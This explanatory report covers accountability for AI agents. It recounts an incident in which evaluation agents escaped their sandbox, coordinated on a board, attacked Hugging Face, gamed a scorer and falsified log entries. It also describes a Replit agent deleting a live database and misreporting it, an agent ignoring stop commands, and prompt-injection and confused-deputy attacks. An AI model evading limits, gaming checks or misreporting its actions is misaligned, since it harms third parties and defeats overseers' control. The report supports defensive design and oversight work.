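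In simulations, Du and Chen applied the same forgeries to a certified record and to a copy without signatures or seals. The forgeries never changed the verdict from the certified record, but in the unsigned copy they caused an innocent participant to be blamed in all 450 tests. Audita can't prevent deletions, so it reports a range of possible responsibility that widens when messages are missing. In 450 tests, the true value always fell within the range, and Audita flagged every deletion and identified the missing message's author.

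Attackers with valid signing keys made an innocent agent a real cause of the harm in all 600 simulated incidents by sending a harmful command only if that agent had sent a certain message first. Audita identified the attacker each time and never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had breached no duty.

Du and Chen's evidence on blame is weaker than their evidence on tampering. Audita scored perfectly on 1,002 simulated incidents, but the correct answers follow from the same definitions of duty and responsibility that it uses, so the scores mainly show that it applies those definitions correctly. In tests on agents solving school mathematics problems, its error was 0.159 (0 would be perfect), compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly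 less often than the judges did.

The guarantees rest on three assumptions, and the insurer's system would have trouble meeting at least two of them. The first is that the company can rerun its agents exactly. The insurer's model runs on a vendor's computers, so repeated runs would give only statistical support. The second is that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, about 0.16 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita still produced no false blame. Agents do find other channels. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. The third assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. The insurer would do better to keep the keys in the harness, where agents can't read them.

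## The Hugging Face intrusion and what its records could show

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work offline and alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. They could read the agents' messages and written reasoning but still had to leave some basic questions open.

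### The warnings before the intrusion

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of text. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given these were the most likely to look for another way to pass. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these 198.

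OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff link it to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
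| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to another ExploitGym run |
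| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. That is a little harsh on the staff who responded on 5 July, because they revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known gaps. But they did not address the agents' behaviour, and the agents found another gap within days. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page of updates, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks.

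### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection can't show how common participation was, because agents that stayed out of the attack left fewer of those signs. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the main board. From the larger set, the investigators learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of some project, was part of an agent's name.

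They checked how complete the larger set was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The invented insurer could test its logs the same way, by picking payments from the bank's list and looking in the logs for the step that made each one.

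Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents read most of the material. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and some of their work was poor. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and had described the change misleadingly. The first analysis didn't make the deception clear, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

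The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but aren't confident that they would have detected it. They say they couldn't have examined so much material in the time they had without AI help. Few companies would pay people to read a thousand transcripts of this length, so investigators of large incidents will probably also have to choose between examining less material and relying on AI that might deceive them undetected.

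### Roles, spread and motive

The investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, which let them reconstruct the agents' roles. One agent started the main board after concluding that its own task was impossible. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, the second agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

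This second agent wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, though it might look like one. A third agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and a way to extract data from the company's servers the next morning. That afternoon, a fourth got further in and began directing others.

Participation spread quickly. The investigators counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to METR, the reason they gave most often was curiosity about how the automated scorer worked.

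Early accounts gave a different motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's technical report still gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers about two days before the attack, and mainly wanted to learn how to make the scorer accept those answers as legitimate. This explanation seems stronger because it relies on what the agents could already do as well as on what they wrote. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but a list of actions alone probably couldn't have established the motive, because a record that a file was copied doesn't show why the agents copied it.

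The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not implemented. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine how they had obtained each answer. Hundreds of agents then based their work on this mistake, much as the insurer's agents based theirs on the $40,000. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model, which may be why so many drew the same wrong conclusion. They also repeated this conclusion to one another on the board.

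### Gaps and false entries

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are good enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first.

The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July, though something outside the agents probably stopped them. They included all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and nobody can say how much further the agents that stopped earlier would have got.

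The names on the board were weak evidence of who had written a message, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators had better evidence, because they could find the step in a transcript where an agent had written a message.

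OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents again gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and all of the falsifications were small-scale tests. Even a tamper-evident log is therefore not independent evidence if the agent could interfere with the software that produced it. The investigators argue that if agents had falsified records more ambitiously, some half-successful attempts would probably have turned up. This is reasonable, but it relies on what they didn't find.

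OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. It would be safest to compare the transcripts with a record on a machine the agents never controlled, but the agents had gained control of machines at both companies.

### What the agents did and what OpenAI decided

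Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), disputed that the agents had gone rogue. He said that people at OpenAI had decided to switch off safeguards and that the agents had followed the instructions in their prompt.

OpenAI did disable some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It also gave some agents budgets that lasted for days, and let agents that were supposed to be isolated share an internal service. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. During training, models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, which made them more likely to do it again. In OpenAI's later experiments, the settings it uses for customers could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

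Cools's point about the instructions is weaker. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length in their written reasoning and went to great trouble to get around it. But OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, as Forlini points out, so the public can't check the wording.

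OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, and on 27 June the staff who received an alert advised against stopping it. A more promising change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

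OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for this, but calls the episode "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure."

### Who answers for the intrusion

Probably no single agent caused the attack. Agents had been improvising boards since May, and some had opened a different board several hours before the main one, so another board might have served the same purpose if the main one had never been started. If the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials had missed them, another of the hundreds on the board might have found them. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this by rerunning the events, because the company has deactivated the research model and the investigators couldn't query it. It makes more sense to fix the impossible tasks and the shared service,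 because they affected all the agents.

No person authorised the attack. OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, and its researchers launched the agents. The agents then gave one another assignments and approvals, but none had any authority over Hugging Face's systems to pass on.

Moral responsibility depends on who at OpenAI knew what. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that its significance wasn't apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. This is Thompson's problem of many hands. Before the evaluations resumed, people at the company collectively knew that agents had reached the internet, exchanged messages and taken over an internal system. They could have foreseen another escape, even if they couldn't have guessed that Hugging Face would be the target. In their favour, they had closed the routes they knew about.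 OpenAI's account refers to "on-call response staff" and "leaders", so it isn't clear whether any one person knew all of this by then.

The legal question is also open. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent would matter more in a criminal case than in a claim for compensation. If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, and the earlier warnings would be useful evidence of negligence. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, mentions an official investigation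 by Alabama.

### How independent the investigation was

Most of the case against calling Wijk and colleagues' work independent comes from the terms they disclosed. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but left out the matters on which OpenAI had most to lose: how well its safeguards worked, how good its own investigation was and how the behaviour arose in training.

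OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty and removed some background on how the research model was trained and used. The investigators say they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

According to The Decoder, METR had asked that investigators be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. In this case, investigators could do none of these with the research model.

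In the investigators' defence, they took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they describe. OpenAI gave them more data and time when they reported gaps, and the investigators' published account of the motive differs from the company's.

Their findings about the agents therefore deserve a good deal of trust, allowing for the errors they describe. Their report can't be used to clear OpenAI's managers, because they had agreed not to assess the managers' decisions. OpenAI's own report covers some of those decisions, but Wijk and colleagues didn't see it before publication or check its claims. METR was only partly a forum in Bovens's sense. It could ask questions and publish its judgement, but OpenAI had a say in which questions it asked and didn't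 have to accept any consequences. A court or regulator that can demand documents and question staff would be better placed to examine the restart on 7 July.

### How long it took to tell those affected

On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it. The Australian government did not hear for 84 days that an OpenAI agent had got into its Medicare portal, whereas staff at the UK AI Security Institute contained their July test incident within an hour. Notification and containment times aren't strictly comparable, but these suggest that the delays came from how people monitored the agents and reported what they saw, not from a technical limit on how fast they could notice.

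Hugging Face heard sooner than the Australian government partly because it had detected the attack itself. Its records contained thousands of the agents' actions, but on 16 July it didn't know which company was behind them. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and got in touch. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI held much fuller evidence, because the agents had coordinated the attack on a message board in its systems, but its staff didn't connect the agents to the attack until 20 July.

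OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised that its agents were involved, so it would not have been late under a legal deadline that ran from that recognition. A deadline that ran from the first alert about the agents would have put more pressure on OpenAI to investigate, but it would also have required staff to warn outsiders before knowing whether anyone outside the company was affected.

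## Limiting what each agent can do

Logs and investigations help after an agent has caused harm, but narrow permissions limit the harm in advance, even if nobody can predict which agent will make a mistake.

Computer scientists have called this principle least privilege since the 1970s. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines it as giving an entity the minimum privilege it needs for its stated function. Agents have often started with much more privilege than that. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents at that time could call any of their tools at any moment by default and had full access to the user's data.

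For the payment agent, least privilege could mean these limits:

| Limit | Rule | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | It can pay claims but can't edit policies or send email | Raising a customer's policy limit to fit a payment |
| Data | It can read only the claim it is paying | Leaking other customers' files |
| Amount | $5,000 per payment | Paying $40,000 by mistake |
| Destination | Only the bank account the customer registered when she bought the policy | Paying an account number that a forger put on an invoice |
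| Duration | Its access to a claim ends after an hour | Paying the same claim again next month |

Software outside the model has to enforce these rules. Operating systems do this with the kernel, the protected core of the system, which decides which files each program can open. The gateway that records the insurer's tool calls could enforce the limits in the same way. The payment agent would ask the gateway to make a payment. If the rules allowed the payment, the gateway would make it using the bank password, which the agent would never see.

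*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that permissions can depend on the current step. The payment agent does not need to send money while it is still reading the file, so the gateway could refuse every payment until the claim is approved.

### Why an instruction isn't enough

The insurer could instead write "never pay more than $5,000" in the agent's instructions. The agent would probably obey most of the time, but nothing would stop the payment if it didn't.

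In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. SaaStr says it warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes during a freeze. The agent still deleted the live database, including records of 1,206 executives, and then falsely claimed that the data couldn't be recovered. SaaStr got it back. Fortune (2025) reported similar figures but relied on posts by SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

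The agent could delete the data because it had direct access to the live database. SaaStr hadn't realised that the test and live versions of its app shared one database, and it found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

Replit has since separated the test and live databases. According to its documentation, the agent can edit the test database but can only read a copy of the live one. Changes to the live database's structure take effect when the user publishes the app and approves them. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because it writes the app, and the published app can change that data. If the agent wrote faulty code for removing old accounts, the app could delete the wrong ones.

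The other case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage people's personal accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting them. Her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, include a screenshot of her telling the agent three times in three minutes to stop while it continued. She had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it.

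Yue thinks her instruction got lost because her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier messages to make room for new ones. The same request had worked on a small test inbox. But she wasn't certain of the cause. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she may have missed one.

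Read-only access would have let the agent make all the suggestions Yue wanted but prevented it from deleting anything, whether it had lost her instruction or ignored it. Her attempts to stop it failed for a similar reason, since a message telling an agent to stop is only more text for the model to read. A stop button in the harness ends the loop.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how often instructions fail. Three models were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation on a computer, then judged 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model permitted all of them because it treated the words "please execute this" as approval. The other two asked for confirmation even before some harmless deletions. Jing concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism." The study is a preprint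 by a single researcher. Many of the cases were deliberate attempts to get around the rule, so the failure rate in ordinary office work is probably lower.

### What a $5,000 cap changes

Suppose the insurer's agents make 10,000 payments and 20 of them (0.2%) are wrong. If the only limit is the $60,000 policy limit, those 20 payments could total $1.2 million. With a cap of $5,000 per payment, they can't total more than $100,000. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because most payments are below the cap and the insurer usually owes part of the money anyway.

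The $5,000 cap doesn't make the agents more accurate. If the intake agent reads $400 as $4,000, the payment still goes through because it is under the cap. The cap also doesn't help a customer with a $4,000 claim if the agents pay only $400 or refuse the claim. And it blocks correct payments as well as wrong ones, so if 5% of 10,000 genuine claims are for more than $5,000, a person has to handle 500 of them.

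The $100,000 figure also depends on the error rate staying at 0.2%. If a popular repair firm changed its invoice layout and the agents misread every claim, a cap on each payment would still allow losses of up to $50 million. So the insurer also needs a limit on total payments, especially since several small payments can add up to a large one. If it normally pays 600 claims a day at an average of $2,000, or $1.2 million in total, a daily limit of $1.8 million would leave some room for busy days.

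Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits like this on how fast an agent can act and how much it can use in total. They compare these limits to the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets, but acknowledge that the thresholds are hard to set. After a bad storm, genuine claims might reach $1.8 million by noon, and the limit would stop payments on the day customers most needed them.

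### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Permissions are harder to control when agents can start other agents. Suppose a storm leads to 200 claims at once, and the assessment agent starts a helper agent for each claim to compare the customer's photographs with the repair estimate.

Each helper should receive only the part of the assessment agent's authority that its task requires. Here, a helper should be able to read the photographs and the estimate for one claim but not approve anything. The software that starts the helper should also refuse to grant any permission that the assessment agent doesn't have. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) warns that if an attacker takes over a sub-agent with overly broad authority, the damage can extend well beyond the sub-agent's task.

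If the assessment agent can spend $5,000 on outside inspections and passes that limit to ten helpers, no helper has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend $50,000. The gateway therefore has to deduct every helper's spending from one shared budget.

An agent's authority can also change while it is working, as it did when the buyer lowered a purchasing agent's limit during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. With these checks, if the claims manager suspended a claim for suspected fraud, the gateway would detect the suspension when the payment agent tried to pay.

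If the claims manager shuts down the assessment agent, its 200 helpers may keep running with nobody supervising them. Every agent, including the helpers, therefore has to pass the shutdown signal to any sub-agents it started. A helper could still miss the signal, perhaps because its connection had dropped, so each one should also have a time limit after which it stops by itself. If both the signal and the time limit fail, a ceiling on the number of sub-agents running at once limits the damage.

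### The confused deputy

An agent can cause harm that its own permissions don't allow if it can persuade another agent to act for it. Security researchers call the second agent a confused deputy, a term the computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also held the billing file. A user without access to the directory asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name. The compiler used its own permission and overwrote the billing file.

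The insurer's intake agent can't pay anyone. But suppose a customer hides an instruction in an uploaded document. The intake agent follows it and tells the payment agent that a $4,800 claim has been approved. The payment agent has permission to pay, and the amount is below the cap, so it pays. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions.

Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this problem because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. The problem also weakens the separation of duties that insurers rely on with human staff. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, a person can't approve their own request, but an agent may be able to approve its own by sending it through another agent.

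The remedy is to treat a message from another agent as a request, not as proof of authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* points out that many systems check only whether the requester holds a valid token (a digital pass), not whether its use still falls under the authority behind the original request. The insurer's gateway could look for the approval in the claims system, where only the assessment agent can record one. It would find none for the $4,800 and refuse to pay. This check wouldn't have stopped the $40,000 payment, because the assessment agent had approved that claim.

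### Harm prevented and tasks lost

Most tests of permission systems for agents use indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads. These tests measure protection against deliberate attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well a system would catch a misread invoice.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the first list from the user's request. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, the rules might permit reading emails but not sending them. The software blocks any call that no rule permits.

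The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more about the task. A separate program then checks whether the new list permits any call that the old one didn't. If it does, someone has to approve the new list; otherwise, it takes effect immediately. If a deceptive email leads the model to propose a dangerous permission, someone still has to approve it before it takes effect.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. They assumed a careless user who approved every new permission. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of updates to the rules needed approval.

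Progent's evaluation also included a coordinator with six specialist agents, using one set of rules for the whole group. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The main experiments used GPT-4o, which is now old. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that Progent does nothing about harmful text that involves no tool call.

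*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies an existing system called CaMeL, which separates planning from reading. One model writes a short program from the user's instruction before it sees any outside data. A second model reads the data but has no tools. So text in an invoice, for example, can change a value in the program or which of its branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

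The researchers found that protecting each agent in this way doesn't protect the whole system. In one test, they planted an instruction in a database containing details of job applicants. An orchestrator got the details from a database agent, summarised them, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The orchestrator's message included the planted instruction with the summary. The notification agent's planner treated the whole message as a command from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

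Peters-Gill and colleagues' version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. The table gives averages for five models. The attack and task figures come from different benchmarks.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks lost, all five models | Tasks lost, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
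| Within each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Within each agent and at handoffs | 0.0% | 24.8 points | 14.3 points |

Protection within each agent was expensive, even for the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Once it was in place, protecting the handoffs added little cost.

Whether the protection justifies the lost tasks depends partly on the model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without any protection, so adding it reduced the number of tasks completed without measurably improving security. But the attacks may have been too easy. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large study. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), crafted attacks on an earlier model, GPT-5, succeeded more than 90% of the time in one of two agent designs.

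The researchers also ran CaMeL without rules about what a tool call could contain. That version would have let the payment agent send $40,000, because paying the claim was already part of the plan. An insurer would need to add the cap itself.

### A fixed workflow instead of an agent

A company can also remove the agent's freedom to choose its next step. In the insurer's case, ordinary software could open each invoice and use a language model to find the total. The software would compare that total with the amount on the customer's claim form, check the policy, and pay if the two amounts matched and were below $5,000. It would send every other claim to a person. The model could return a wrong number but do nothing else, because it would have no tools and no way to instruct another agent.

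Reid and colleagues describe a less drastic version, in which an agent follows a standard operating procedure with tight guardrails. They consider it well suited to simple, high-volume work such as claims processing. However, such an agent is much less general-purpose.

A workflow handles only the cases its designer foresaw, so a claim with two invoices or a handwritten correction would go to a person. If 15% of 600 daily claims were unusual and each took ten minutes, the insurer would need 15 hours of staff time a day, or about two full-time employees. That may be acceptable for an insurer that already employs claims staff.

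In Multi-CaMeL's results, most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In several runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one instead. The parent agent's program carried on with the wrong data, so the fixed plan helped the error spread. But a model wrote each of those plans for a new task, whereas an insurer can improve one workflow over thousands of similar claims and would probably have fewer failures. Nobody can write all the steps in advance for work such as repairing software, where each discovery determines what to do next.

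### The case against narrow permissions

The usual objection is that every limit takes away some of the flexibility people use agents for. Jing built a system that checked each operation outside the model, and it blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Agents that work by clicking on a screen are especially hard to limit. A rule can cap the amount in a payment request, but the same click can open a photograph or confirm a transfer, depending on what is on the screen.

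The insurer can avoid blocking some legitimate tasks by giving an agent a proper payment tool, with an amount field that the gateway can check, and by keeping screen-clicking agents away from the bank's website. The number of lost tasks also seems to fall as models improve, since the strongest models lost fewer under CaMeL. Even so, a company that blocks one legitimate task in nine will have to pay someone to do those tasks or leave them undone.

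That drawback creates pressure to widen the permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that flexibility tempts developers to hand over broad sets of tools and credentials at the start. Permissions can also widen gradually, as when someone at the insurer raises the cap to $60,000 after the tenth blocked claim on a busy Friday and nobody remembers to lower it.

The insurer can grant exceptions that cover one claim and expire the same day, and let only the agents' owner change the cap permanently. It should count how many legitimate tasks its rules block, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends for any such system. If the cap stops 500 correct payments for every wrong one, the insurer should probably redesign the rule before staff find a way around it.

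The software that enforces the limits can also have faults. Jing's tests found four in his system, none of which he had noticed when reviewing the design. In an early version, an agent could get approval for a file, swap the file for another, and run the replacement. In a later version, an agent could sometimes use the same approval twice. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL can sometimes treat a value as trusted when it depends on untrusted data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also under technical limits, but they got around them through an internal service.

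Faults like these are still easier to deal with than a model's unpredictable failure to follow an instruction. Jing's system has only 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, so a company could test it thoroughly. Once he made each approval valid for a single use, the system blocked every attempt to reuse one. Independent layers of protection also help. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% with no protection to 30.8% with the rules and approvals, and to 7.7% when Jing added a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what a program can reach.

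Jing's tests also assumed an agent that was trying to defeat the limits. The insurer's agents weren't doing that when they paid $40,000 for a kitchen floor, and even a crude cap would have blocked the payment.

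## Which actions agents should not take alone

A $5,000 cap stops the payment agent from sending $40,000 for a $4,000 kitchen floor. But sometimes the insurer does owe a customer $40,000. It could let the agent pay once a person has approved, or it could keep agents out of large payments altogether. It has to make the same choice about actions with no dollar amount to cap, such as refusing a claim or restoring the power to a wet kitchen.

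### A test for high stakes

Four questions pick out most of the actions that need a person:

- How much harm could a plausible mistake do to whoever would bear it?
- Could anyone undo the harm, and at what cost?
- Would the mistake affect the rights of people who had no say in using the agent?
- How long would it take for someone to notice?

The size of the harm depends on who bears it. An unpaid $400 claim is trivial for the insurer but may be a month's grocery money for the customer.

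Whether the insurer can undo a mistake depends partly on how soon someone notices it. A bank may be able to recall a transfer within a day, but that doesn't help an insurer that checks its accounts only at the end of the month. In practice, an action is reversible only if people usually find the mistake in time to correct it.

### A ban, a gate or a later review

Only a ban or an approval gate prevents the agent from acting alone. Under a ban, the agent has no tool for the action, so a person decides on it and carries it out, though the agent can still collect the documents. At an approval gate, the agent prepares the action and a person allows or refuses it. With review afterwards, the action goes ahead and a person examines it later, either every time or in a sample.

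An approval gate works when the approver can check the agent's proposal against evidence on her screen, such as an invoice. If the decision depends on something the agent can't show her, such as an electrician's inspection of the wiring, it is better to ban the agent from taking the action.

| Action | Harm from a plausible mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Whose rights are at stake | When someone would notice | Treatment |
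|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer for a missing receipt | A wasted hour | Yes | Nobody's | Within days | Review a small sample |
| Pay $400 for spoiled food | Up to $400 | Rarely | Nobody's | Perhaps never | Review a sample |
| Pay $40,000 | Most of $40,000 | Only within hours | Nobody's | After weeks | Approval gate |
| Refuse a claim | The customer can't afford the repair | Yes, if she complains | The customer's | Perhaps never | Approval gate |
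| Cancel a policy for suspected fraud | An uninsured home and a damaged reputation | Partly | The customer's | Perhaps at her next claim | Ban |
| Restore power to a wet kitchen | A fire, possibly deaths | No | The neighbours' | Within minutes, but too late | Ban |

Refusing a claim is probably the most contentious entry. A wrongful refusal saves the insurer money, so a test based only on the insurer's losses would let agents refuse claims alone. Cancelling a policy for fraud needs more than an approval gate because the customer should have a chance to explain herself before anyone accuses her.

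### Rare errors that nobody can undo

One argument for involving a person is that even a rare error matters if the harm is permanent. When the harm is only financial, comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents can largely settle whether to require one. Suppose 0.2% of payments are wrong, and a review costs $10 and catches 70% of the wrong ones. If a wrong payment loses $400, each review prevents an average loss of 56 cents. If it loses $36,000, each review prevents an average loss of about $50. Reviews save more than they cost once a wrong payment would lose more than about $7,100.

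This calculation works badly for the fire, because no payment can compensate someone who has died. The insurer also can't know the error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 power restorations end in a fire, it would need about 300,000 restorations in a row without a fire, which would take 150 years at 2,000 a year. Simulations are faster, but they test only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

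Nobody has measured electricians' error rates that finely either. The argument therefore supports a second check on any dangerous action, whether a person or an agent takes it. It is somewhat stronger for agents, because every copy of an agent may make the same mistake in the same conditions.

### Agents can't be punished

Another argument is that a high-stakes decision should belong to someone who can suffer consequences for it. In the opinion article *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) blame some of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at every step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can adopt moral principles for itself. If a company attributes a failure to its agent's "autonomous behaviour", people can take the word in the philosophers' sense and think the agent is responsible.

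Medsker and Virmani reply that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, a person defined its permissions and a person authorised its use. That is right, but it weakens the case for approving each action. If the head of operations already answers for the permissions, the insurer can hold that person accountable without an approval step. The argument justifies naming an owner for the agents, but it justifies having someone approve each payment only if that person has the time and evidence to make a real decision, since otherwise the approver is there mainly to take the blame.

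### Owing someone a human decision

Suppose the agents refuse a customer's claim because they classify her leak as gradual. A person could listen when she says a plumber inspected the pipe in March, and could make an exception if the rule fits her case badly. On this view, the insurer owes her that hearing even if the agents are right more often than its staff.

The argument doesn't apply to every decision. Few customers want to wait for a person to approve a $400 payment in their favour. Some customers would prefer a quick decision from an agent to a slow one from a clerk, so the insurer might let them choose. And a person who approves a refusal in 48 seconds has hardly considered the customer's case.

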